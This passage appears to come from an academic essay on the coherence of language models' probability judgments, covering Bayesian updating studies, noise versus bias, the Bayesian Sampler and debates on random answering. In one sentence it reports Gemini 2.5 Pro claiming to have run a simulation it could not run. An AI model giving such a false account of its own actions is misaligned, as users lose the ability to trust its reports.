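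He then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known. The average profit from asking the same thing in two formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for models he trained only on the task. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85%, compared with 83% for the task-only models. These results weaken the excuse that no model could be expected to give answers consistent with a conversation it cannot see. They don't show that the trained model is a single believer, since a company could also train two employees to give the same answers.

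### Responding to evidence

Bayesian updating raises the same question about scope, because it compares a credence before some evidence with a credence after it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested updating in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with all three measures of confidence. They asked science, trivia and maths questions either alone or after a passage of evidence, so the two credences come from separate prompts that share only the question.

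A passage that supports the right answer should raise confidence, and it did on every measure. An irrelevant passage should leave confidence unchanged, but it lowered stated confidence in five of the six combinations of model and test. On the science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 0.925 to 0.861.

Passages that reach the right answer by guesswork or vague memory slightly raised token probability and answer frequency, so by those two measures the models treat somebody's guess as support for an answer. But in five of the six combinations, stated confidence was a little lower than with no passage at all, so by that measure they treat the guess as a reason for mild doubt.

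The results for misleading evidence are harder to interpret, because Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whichever answer the model gave. In their example, a model answers "mitochondria" with a confidence of 0.9 and then, after a misleading passage, "chloroplasts" with 0.8. The two numbers concern different propositions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the model updated correctly. A Bayesian who trusted the passage might well become confident of the wrong answer. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on the maths problems rose from 0.74 to 0.93 after misleading passages, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

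Filbry and colleagues avoided this problem by including everything needed to calculate the correct credence in the prompt, which described some invented proteins, their statistical properties and the result of a laboratory test. In one example, two of four proteins remained plausible, with correct credences of 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B stated 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the correct values when it could reason first. In a harder problem, the correct credence for one protein was 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 0.85 after claiming to have run a simulation, which it had no means of doing. With access to a programming tool, it ran the simulation and got 0.27.

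These experiments show that a model can work out the right credence from numbers in a prompt, but not that its own credences obey Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing whether they do with a game of Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. In separate prompts, they asked the model how likely the answers so far would be for each animal, combined these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the model's overall judgment of which animals still fitted. Without reasoning, the two soon diverged, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

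Some of the improvement in Twenty Questions may come from the change of measure rather than from reasoning. Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for the models that didn't reason and stated confidence for those that did, and these two measures gave very different results for Qwen3.8-27B in Li and colleagues' tests.

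## Noise and bias in repeated probability judgments

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.70 for rain in one conversation and 0.40 for dry weather in another. The extra 0.10 could be noise, meaning that the model's answers scatter around averages that add up to 1 and this pair happened to land high. It could also be bias, meaning that the averages themselves add up to more than 1. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking both questions repeatedly, but whether they judge the model rational may depend on whether they score each answer or the average.

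### Noise without bias

Imagine a model that gives rain a probability of 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. It gives dry weather 0.2 or 0.4, also half the time each. The answers come from separate conversations, so neither affects the other, and four pairs are equally likely:

| Rain | Dry weather | Sum | A bettor's certain profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | $0.20, by buying both tickets |
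| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | $0.20, by selling both tickets |

The averages, 0.7 and 0.3, are coherent, but half the pairs violate the probability axioms. A bettor who sees both numbers before betting can guarantee a profit of $0.20 on each of those pairs, an average of $0.10 across all pairs.

A bettor who has to choose sides before seeing the numbers gains nothing on average. Buying both tickets every time costs $1 on average and pays $1, because the gain in the top row cancels the loss in the bottom row. Selling both every time also breaks even on average, and backing only one side is a bet on the weather.

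The certain profit therefore comes entirely from choosing bets after seeing the model's numbers. Someone who can ask about rain again doesn't need the question about dry weather, since they can buy a rain ticket when the model states 0.6 and sell one when it states 0.8. Most people who consult a chatbot can also react to its answer, because they read it before they act.

### Scoring single answers and scoring their mean

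The example is one case of a general result about the largest guaranteed profit, which Andrews and Sarkar compute by linear programming. For fixed stakes b, the guaranteed profit at prices p is

minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢMᵢⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢpᵢ

where, as before, Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The prices appear only in the last term, so raising one by a cent changes the profit by the same amount whatever the price was before.

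Now let the prices vary from draw to draw, and find the stakes that do best against the average prices. Placing those same stakes on every draw earns, on average, exactly what they earn against the average prices. A bettor who chooses the best stakes for each draw does at least as well. If V(p) is the largest guaranteed profit at prices p, then

average of V(p) ≥ V(average of p)

This property makes V a convex function of the prices, so the average incoherence of single draws is never less than the incoherence of their mean. In the rain example, with stakes limited to a total size of 1, V is 0.10 for the top and bottom rows and zero for the middle ones. It averages 0.05 over single draws but is zero at the average prices.

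The two scores are equal if the same stakes are best for every draw. Suppose the model gives rain 0.6 or 0.8 as before, but dry weather 0.4 or 0.6. The sums are then 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4, so selling both tickets never loses money. The average distance from 1 is 0.2 for both single pairs and the mean pair. Noise adds to measured incoherence only when it puts some sums above 1 and others below.

The inequality holds for the size of the violations but not for how often they occur. If nine pairs in ten add up to exactly 1 and the tenth adds up to 1.5, only 10% of single pairs break the axioms, but the averaged pair adds up to 1.05 and breaks them too. Averaging could therefore make a model look worse when researchers count even tiny violations, as Filbry and colleagues did.

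### How much incoherence noise alone would produce

Averaging a few answers removes only part of the noise. In the rain example, a single pair of answers misses a sum of 1 by 0.10 on average. Averaging four answers to each question first reduces the miss to about 0.055, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 0.011. The 0.055 is accurate for the four-answer averages, but it would be wrong to report it as the incoherence of the model's mean answers.

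Li and colleagues estimated how large a gap noise alone would create by comparing Jev's two answers to each question:

noise floor = average of |(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

Here s is the probability of "the label is X", n is the probability of "the label is not X", and the subscripts mark the runs. Subtracting one run from the other cancels any constant bias. The difference between two draws is spread √2 times as widely as a single draw, so the formula divides by √2. The formula is exact only for noise with a bell-shaped distribution, but in the rain example it gives 0.106, close to the true 0.10.

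Jev's average gap on negation was 0.064, about five times its noise floor of 0.013, and averaging the two runs only reduced the gap to 0.063. The token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B had a gap of 0.293 and a noise floor of 0.006. Nearly all of the incoherence is therefore stable in both cases.

A low noise floor is less informative when stated confidence is collected at temperature 0, as Li and colleagues did for Qwen3.8-27B. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model puts the probability of rain at 0.8 in 55% of samples and 0.6 in the rest, and the probability of dry weather at 0.4 in 55% of samples and 0.2 in the rest. If each number is one token, greedy decoding always returns 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2, however often the questions are repeated. The excess of 0.2 looks like a large bias, but most of it is noise that greedy decoding has turned into a constant error, since the mean answers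 at temperature 1 are 0.71 and 0.31, which add up to 1.02.

### Bias that averaging leaves in place

Absolute gaps mix noise with bias, while signed sums let noise cancel. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used signed sums called probabilistic identities, which psychologists had developed to study people. An identity is a combination of probabilities that must equal zero, such as

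P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. They wrote 24 pairs of events, twelve about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and twelve about politics, such as "Britain left the EU" and "Greece left the EU". They asked for the probabilities of the single events and of combinations such as "rainy and cold" or "rainy or cold", and told the models to reply only with a number between 0 and 1. Each model answered every prompt at temperature 0, and five times at temperature 1.

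They then combined the answers into eight identities. Two have equal numbers of positive and negative terms, four have one extra positive term, and two have two extra. In earlier experiments with people, the balanced identities averaged about zero. The others came out too high, and the excess was twice as large with two extra positive terms as with one.

All four language models showed the same pattern. The larger version in each family deviated less than the smaller one, but no model was fully coherent. Random errors that are as often too high as too low can't explain the pattern, because they would cancel in every identity. A constant pull towards the middle could explain it, since someone who answered 0.5 to everything would get 0 on the balanced identities, 0.5 on those with one surplus positive term and 1 on those with two.

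### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment that Zhu published with Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater in 2020. The sampler produces incoherent answers from coherent beliefs in three steps.

1. The thinker has an underlying probability θ for each event, and these probabilities obey the axioms.
2. To judge an event, the thinker draws N samples from memory or imagination and counts the number x in which the event happens. On average, x is Nθ.
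3. A few samples are a poor guide, since three rainy days out of three would suggest that rain is certain. The thinker therefore combines the count with a prior, an initial expectation about θ that is symmetrical around 0.5. The usual choice is a Beta(β, β) distribution, which has the same effect as adding β imaginary samples with the event and β without it.

The judgment is then (x + β)/(N + 2β), and its average over many repetitions is

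average judgment = θ × N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

With β = 1 and N = 8, the average judgment is 0.8θ + 0.1, so a probability of 0.7 is judged as 0.66 on average and one of 0.1 as 0.18.

Now take an identity with one surplus positive term, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). The underlying probabilities cancel because they are coherent. What remains is β/(N + 2β) twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the average is β/(N + 2β), or 0.1. For a numerical check, let A be rain and B cold weather, with these underlying probabilities:

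| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Cold | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Rainy and cold | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Cold but not rainy | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Rainy but not cold | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The identity with one surplus term gives 0.66 + 0.18 − 0.74 = 0.10, and the balanced one gives 0.66 + 0.34 − 0.26 − 0.74 = 0. The probabilities of the three ways to be rainy or cold should add up to the probability of "rainy or cold", but their sum exceeds it by 0.26 + 0.50 + 0.18 − 0.74 = 0.20, as expected with two surplus terms.

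P(A) and P(not A) still add up to exactly 1 on average, because the prior pulls 0.7 down to 0.66 and pushes 0.3 up to 0.34. A researcher who checked only negation and averaged many answers would therefore call this thinker coherent. Single answers would suggest that the thinker is incoherent, because with eight samples behind each judgment, the stated probabilities of rain and no rain add up to exactly 1 in only about 22% of pairs.

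Averaging a thousand judgments would not change the bias of 0.1, since every judgment includes the same prior. The bias shrinks only if the thinker draws more samples before each judgment. With N = 98 and β = 1, it would be 0.01.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest using measured incoherence to correct a model's probabilities. In the example, the identity with one surplus term gives a constant of 0.1. The multiplier must then be 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 recovers 0.70. The correction works only if the pull toward 0.5 is equally strong for all events, and Zhu and Griffiths leave testing the method to future work.

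### Probability theory plus noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had proposed a rival account, probability theory plus noise, in 2014. They too assume coherent underlying probabilities and a thinker who counts samples, but they replace the prior with errors in recording. In its simplest version, the thinker misrecords each sample with probability d, counting a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy. The average judgment is then

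θ × (1 − d) + (1 − θ) × d = (1 − 2d)θ + d

With d = 0.1 this is again 0.8θ + 0.1. The two accounts predict the same average for every identity, including an average of 1 for P(A) + P(not A). The noise in Costello and Watts's theory creates a bias because an error in recording a very unlikely event can hardly make it seem less likely, so the errors don't cancel.

The accounts differ in how much single judgments vary. If an event has an underlying probability of zero, the Bayesian Sampler with β = 1 and N = 8 answers 0.1 every time. Under Costello and Watts's theory, a thinker with eight samples and d = 0.1 would answer 0 about 43% of the time and 0.125 or more otherwise, also averaging 0.1. The lean towards the middle is a mistake in their theory, but in the Bayesian Sampler it is a reasonable allowance for having seen only a few samples.

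Zhu and Griffiths concede that their data don't distinguish the two accounts. The models' answers varied most across the five repeats when their mean was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts and as happens in people. But any number between 0 and 1 has less room to vary near the ends, and five answers give only a rough estimate of variance.

They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, under certain assumptions, one can rewrite next-token prediction as Bayesian inference about a hidden cause of the text. One assumption is that the order of the tokens doesn't matter, which they admit may not strictly hold for language models. A simpler explanation, which the identities don't rule out, is that the models learned from text in which people give probabilities with human biases.

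### What newer models do

Li and colleagues' recent data allow a further check, although they didn't design their study for it. For each item, exactly one of three labels applies, so a coherent model must give "the label is X" an average probability of 1/3 and its complement 2/3. If a pull towards the middle adds a constant c to every judgment and multiplies θ by 1 − 2c, the probabilities of the three labels add up to 1 + c. Jev's added up to 1.14, so c would be 0.14. This predicts the other averages:

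| Question | Coherent average | With a pull of c = 0.14 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | Qwen3.8-27B, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| "One of the other two" | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |
| "The label is not X" | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |

Jev's judgments closely match the prediction for "one of the other two" but not for "the label is not X", which means the same thing. They match for "the label is X" because c comes from those judgments. Jev's answers also vary much less than the Bayesian Sampler predicts. With eight samples per judgment, two answers to a question with θ = 0.7 would differ by about 0.15 on average, while Jev's repeated answers differed by 0.012. Jev would need hundreds of samples per judgment to be this consistent, and a prior would then have to be correspondingly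 strong to still affect its answers.

The pull towards the middle doesn't explain Qwen3.8-27B's results. Its token probabilities are too low for all three questions. Its stated confidence is about right for "the label is X" but too high for "the label is not X", where the pull would make it too low.

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5 with Americans who had judged the candidates' chances in several states shortly before the 2020 presidential election. They ran GPT-5 at temperature 1 in 553 sessions of 78 questions. Each session began with one human participant's age, gender, education and home state.

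| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1: Trump wins a state, Biden wins it | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from 1: the four possible results in two states | 1.25 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" judged more probable than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less probable than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The human figure of 1.25 is too large for the Bayesian Sampler with a symmetrical prior, because even a thinker who drew no samples would answer 0.5 four times, for a total of 2 and a distance of 1. GPT-5 shows almost no pull towards the middle in these sums. In nearly all its remaining errors, it rated "A and B" as more likely than only one of the two events, or "A or B" as less likely than only one of them. Knowledge of the 2020 result doesn't explain the low error rates, because they were even lower when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about unnamed candidates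 in 2028.

However, GPT-5's answers within a session were not independent. Its prompt included the last seven questions and answers, and each session began with the six questions about single states, so when it rated Biden's chances in a state after Trump's, it could see the number it had given Trump. Its numbers did vary between sessions, and the published test statistics imply that the gap between its numbers for Trump and Biden in Georgia had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. But the two numbers moved in opposite directions, so their sum hardly changed.

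In the rain example, this corresponds to a model that always pairs 0.6 with 0.4 and 0.8 with 0.2. Its average and noise on each question are unchanged, but every pair adds up to 1. The study therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5's answers would fit together across separate conversations. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the memory window to matter little, but they didn't vary it. The four-way sums are some evidence for their view, because there were probably too many questions about two states for the window to hold all four relevant answers.

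### Whether wording counts as noise or bias

Whether an inconsistency is noise or bias depends on what counts as a repetition. *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026) reports that the model JevK5 gives severely conflicting probabilities for the same case when only the wording of the question changes from positive to negative. If repeating means sending the same prompt again, this conflict is a bias, and no number of samples will remove it. If the positive and negative questions count as two measurements of one opinion, it is noise. For example, a model that gives rain 0.70 and dry weather 0.40 has put the chance of rain at 0.70 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.65. The mean is coherent by construction, because the researcher computes the probability of dry weather as 1 − 0.65.

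*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) proposes a test for simulated people who revise a probability after seeing evidence and other people's estimates. The test replaces the claim with its opposite and every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p, but leaves the evidence unchanged. According to the paper, the axioms alone don't require answers from separate calls to agree, but agreement is a condition for reading the numbers as opinions that don't depend on wording.

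Some studies measure how much prompt wording contributes to error instead of deciding in advance whether to count it as noise or bias. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) divides squared error among the choice of model, the prompt, the item, the material being rated and their interactions. If the prompt accounts for a large share, developers could reduce the error by changing the prompt, whereas error common to all models and prompts would be harder to fix.

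Translating words into numbers can also introduce a bias. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the numbers that models and people attach to probability words. The numbers for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100%, but they add up to less, and the gap is smaller for models than for people. A model that always called rain likely and dry weather unlikely would therefore seem incoherent after the translation, even though its words never vary and don't contradict each other.

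### Splitting a model's errors into bias and variance

All these tests compare a model's answers with one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead measured bias from the correct answer. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split the average error over many samples into two parts:

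error = bias² + variance

Suppose it rains, and the model gives rain a probability of 0.6 or 0.8 equally often. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean answer of 0.7 is 0.3 away from the true value of 1, so the bias² is 0.09, and the variance is 0.01. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 10% in this case. If it stays dry, the same answers have a bias² of 0.49 and the same variance, so their error-incoherence is 2%.

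Unlike coherence with the axioms, error-incoherence thus depends on the facts. A model that always gives rain 0.8 and dry weather 0.4 has no variance and so no error-incoherence, but a bettor could take money from it every time. The reverse is also possible. For their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for the probabilities of all four options in one reply and told them that these must add up to 1. Nearly all the replies followed the format, so almost every answer was coherent, even if the answers varied widely from sample to sample.

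The experiments used at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. On the multiple-choice tests, the samples came from three runs on each of ten random sets of worked examples, so some of the variance comes from differences in the prompt. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on both science questions and programming tasks. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

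Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question of GPQA, a difficult science test, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias remained. In the rain example, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.01 to about 0.0003, but the total error only from 0.10 to about 0.09.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure its size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 100%, although it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this definition. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's lead researchers, replied that the nearly accurate model would be in a much better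 position. That is true, but it is better because its error is small, which error-incoherence doesn't capture.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments don't settle its conclusion, because the main experiment sorts questions by how much reasoning the models used. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this also sorts them by difficulty. They compared samples on the same question and found that those with longer reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence, with similar accuracy. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but a model may also write more on runs in which it is uncertain, so the long reasoning could result from the variance rather than cause it.

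## Whether answering at random is irrational

Researchers can average out the noise in a model's answers, but most users see only one answer. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.70, two users who ask it the same question get opposite answers 42% of the time. One could call that irrational, even if the answers are unbiased on average, on the principle that the same question on the same evidence should get the same answer.

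Whether a model breaks this norm depends on what counts as its answer. The weights and the prompt determine the output distribution, so apart from rounding differences the model assigns "yes" the same probability, 0.70, in every fresh conversation. The model therefore treats every user alike if we judge its output distribution, but contradicts itself if we judge its samples.

### Ties, disputed questions and requests for variety

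The norm is too strict for ties. In a well-known puzzle, Buridan's donkey stands between two equally attractive piles of hay and has no reason to prefer one. Icard (2019) notes in *Why Be Random?* that decision theory accepts any way of breaking the tie, random or not, so the donkey makes no mistake if it goes left on Monday and right on Tuesday.

Language models often break ties by a fixed habit. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models choose between two moves in a game. When the prizes made the moves equally attractive and the models reasoned before answering, they nearly always picked whichever move the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 31B did so in all 1,440 replies, and three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. Reversing the order of the moves therefore usually changed a model's choice. Each move came first in half the prompts, so each was chosen about half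 the time overall, although hardly any of the choices were random.

The norm is more controversial when the evidence is hard to weigh, as in a trial with conflicting testimony. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational response, and permissivism is its denial. Much of the recent debate goes back to Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). White imagines a pill that produces at random either the belief that a defendant is guilty or the belief that he is innocent. A model that samples its verdict works much like this pill. If both beliefs would be rational, it is hard to see what weighing the evidence achieves that the pill does not.

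Meacham (2013) argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that White's arguments fail. Permissivists commonly reply to White that people may weigh evidence differently, but each should follow their own standards. Someone who forms a belief by taking a random pill, as in White's example, does not do this. The reply does not defend a single thinker who gives opposite verdicts by chance.

*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* mentions a claimed counterexample to Uniqueness, the "reasoning room", that is closer to the case of a language model. The people in the room share their evidence but reason in different ways, all of them reliable, and sometimes reach opposite conclusions. Two runs of a reasoning model can also weigh the same evidence differently. If each conversation is a separate believer, the runs are like two people in the room. If the weights are the believer, a single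 believer is picking its way of reasoning at random, and White's objection applies again.

Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend Uniqueness by asking what we use the word "rational" for. One use is to decide whose opinions to defer to, and they argue that permissivism conflicts with that use. Their argument poses a problem for a chatbot that answers disputed questions at random. If "guilty" and "innocent" are equally rational verdicts, a user who learns that the chatbot is rational has no reason to adopt the verdict it happened to give.

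Even if true, permissivism would excuse only some of the variation. It is true if even one body of evidence permits two responses, and that case may be unlike anything people ask chatbots. A milder version allows only different credences on the same evidence, such as 0.5 and 0.7. It might excuse a model whose stated confidence moves between 50% and 70%, but not one that flatly answers "yes" in one conversation and "no" in the next. Neither version excuses a model that sometimes names Sofia Coppola as the director of *Fight Club*.

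When a request calls for variety, giving the same answer each time is a fault. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 78% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 52% of the time. They also asked it to answer A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. It answered A every time, although it described the distribution correctly when asked.

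Variation in a model's answers matters to researchers who use it to simulate survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people and had it answer each opinion question 50 times as each person. For 57% of the person-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. The simulated people therefore lacked most of the variation the researchers wanted to study.

### A good forecast and a bad rule for acting

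The usual argument against randomising on a factual question is the calculation already made for the biased coin. If a well-calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, always answering "yes" is right 70% of the time, while sampling the answer from the model's probabilities is right only 58%. Psychologists call this kind of sampling probability matching. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) describes it as the norm in people and animals, and as a long-standing puzzle because always choosing the likelier option earns more reward.

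The loss is limited. If the likelier answer has probability p, matching costs

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

Compared with always giving the likelier of two answers, matching loses no accuracy when p, the probability of that answer, is 0.5 or 1. The loss peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75, where the model clearly favours one answer but is far from certain of it.

Icard gives the general argument. If someone answers "yes" with probability q and "no" otherwise, the expected value is a weighted average of the values of always saying "yes" and always saying "no". Here it is 0.70q + 0.30(1 − q), or 0.30 + 0.40q, which is highest when q is 1. An average can't exceed the largest of the values averaged, so a random choice can match the best option's expected value but never exceed it. The argument assumes that the agent has probabilities for the possible situations, and that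 the situation doesn't depend on how the agent chooses.

A model might still match probabilities because of the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining. If "yes" comes next 70% of the time and the model gives it probability q, the average penalty is

−0.70 ln q − 0.30 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest where 0.70/q = 0.30/(1 − q), which means at q = 0.70. If "yes" is also the right answer 70% of the time, we can compare the penalty with the accuracy of an answer sampled from the same distribution:

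| Probability of "yes" | Average penalty | Accuracy of a sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 58% |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 69.6% |
| 1 | infinite | 70% |

The distribution that makes the best forecast is therefore a poor rule for choosing answers. The 0.70 itself is fine, but the loss occurs when the decoder samples its answer from the forecast.

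Prediction can also interfere with tasks that involve no uncertainty. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, although the cipher determined the answer in both cases.

However, always taking the most probable token isn't a good rule for every kind of text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the analogy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads is the best guess for each toss, but the chance of a hundred heads in a row is only about one in 38,000. Similarly, a story in which every word is the most predictable one is unlike the stories people write. The argument against randomising is an argument for choosing the best option, and in fiction the best continuation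 is often not the most probable one.

As the biased coin example illustrates, rewarding correct guesses should push a model away from matching, and some evidence suggests that later training does this. Jang and colleagues asked OLMo 2, whose developers have released every stage of its training, to answer with stated probabilities. They measured the share of probability that would have to move to turn its actual answer distribution into the requested one. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training on tasks with checkable answers. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models consistently choose whichever option has the higher requested probability, even when the two are almost equal, and suggests that rewards for verifiably correct answers cause or amplify this.

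The same training that makes a model better at answering questions may therefore make it worse at simulating dice rolls. Some variation also remains after this training. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025), models asked to estimate a stranger's life expectancy behaved as though they were sampling, but on a coin-flipping task, decision patterns differed between models.

### Opponents and limited memory

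Randomness can help when someone is trying to predict the choice. In one version of Foster's game, the model chooses Top or Bottom while an opponent chooses Left or Right. The model earns $80 for Top and Left, $20 for Bottom and Right, and $10 otherwise. The opponent earns $20 whenever the model gets $10, and $10 otherwise. An opponent who expects Top will play Right, leaving the model with $10. If the model plays each move half the time, the opponent gains nothing by guessing, and the model earns at least $15 on average.

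When they reasoned first, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies, similar to the 96% of people who chose it in an earlier experiment. A random number generator helped models follow probabilities prescribed in the prompt, but most remained exploitable in the game. Anyone who can query the same model beforehand can discover these habits.

Icard grants that an ideal Bayesian would form probabilities for the opponent's moves and pick the best reply. A footballer about to take a penalty has no time to do that, so shooting left or right at random may be the best plan he knows. This defends randomness for an agent that can't work out good probabilities before it has to act, such as a model facing a clever opponent, but not for a model that already has a calibrated probability for a factual answer.

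Icard's other defence applies to an agent with limited memory, even if it has unlimited time to think. He imagines a driver who will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads. Each sign has a 10% chance of being watched by a police officer, and a ticket costs 20 units, so skipping a sign costs 2 units on average. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K units in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, for an expected total cost of about 27.1 units.

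A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't carry out that plan. Always stopping gives a loss of 28.1, and always skipping gives a loss of 70. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 gives an average loss of about 27.4, which is lower than under either fixed rule. The earlier argument against randomising fails here because a driver without memory can skip some signs and stop at others only by choosing at random.

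Randomizing can also help an agent with limited memory learn. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and an agent that can remember only its current guess has to say which. The best fixed rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance after 500, because tails eventually comes up with either coin. If the agent instead switches back to 99% with a probability of about 0.03 after each heads, it is right about 77% of the time however long the series.

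The coin example doesn't apply to a language model within a conversation, where the text includes every toss. Across conversations, the model is like the forgetful driver, because it has no record of what it told other users. If a thousand people ask for a quiet beach near Lisbon, sending them all to the same one would make it crowded, and a model that receives identical prompts can spread the visitors only by choosing at random. Randomness also helps when someone can check the results. If a model solves a maths problem in 20% of its runs, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of including a correct solution, while ten identical runs are no better than one.

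For an ordinary factual question, "yes" doesn't become a worse answer when other people have already heard it, so limited memory gives no reason to vary the answer. A company might still want the answer to vary if it cares how many people are wrong at once. Suppose a thousand users ask and "yes" has a 70% chance of being right. If the model always says "yes", there is a 30% chance that it misleads them all. If it says "yes" 70% of the time, it will mislead about 300 or about 700, which is worse on average but avoids the worst outcome.

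Some people who match probabilities may be looking for patterns. According to *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, some of those who match when events are random are more likely to find a pattern when there is one. This doesn't justify probability matching by a deployed model across conversations, since its weights don't change when an unusual answer turns out to be right.

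### When thinking is expensive

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, defend random answers on the grounds that better ones take more time. They consider a thinker who can't calculate the probability that an action is right, but can imagine possible situations in proportion to their probability. The thinker imagines k situations and takes the action that is right in most of them. If k is 1, the thinker chooses each action with the probability that it is right, which is called probability matching.

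If the better of two actions has a probability of being right that is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1, guessing without samples is right 50% of the time. One sample raises this to 67% and three raise it to 70%. Knowing the exact probabilities would raise it only to 75%, so the first sample provides most of the benefit.

Now suppose each sample takes 0.2 seconds, acting takes 1 second, a right choice earns $1 and a wrong one loses $1. In eight minutes, a thinker who draws one sample makes 400 choices and earns about $133. One who draws three chooses better but makes only 300 choices and earns $120. With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. They think a ratio of about ten is reasonable for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred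 milliseconds.

The theory predicts that people should draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 earlier experiments on probability matching and found that the estimated number of samples rose with the amount a better choice could earn (correlation 0.61). They acknowledge that their argument fails for rare disasters. In Russian roulette, each sample has a five-in-six chance of showing an empty chamber, so someone who draws only one will usually overlook the bullet.

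This defence assumes that the thinker can learn about its probabilities only by sampling. A language model that answers in one token doesn't need to sample, because the network computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary before the decoder draws one. Choosing the most probable token takes no more computation than drawing one at random, so the drop from 70% to 58% saves no computation.

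The defence works better for a model that reasons before it answers. Nobody can read off the probabilities of its final answers, and each further sample requires another run, which may take minutes. One run may well be enough for a trivial question, while a medical one could justify repeated runs and a majority vote. But a run with greedy decoding takes as much computation as a random run, so the argument justifies stopping after one run but doesn't show that the run should be random. Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable answer, so only testing can show which kind of run is more accurate.

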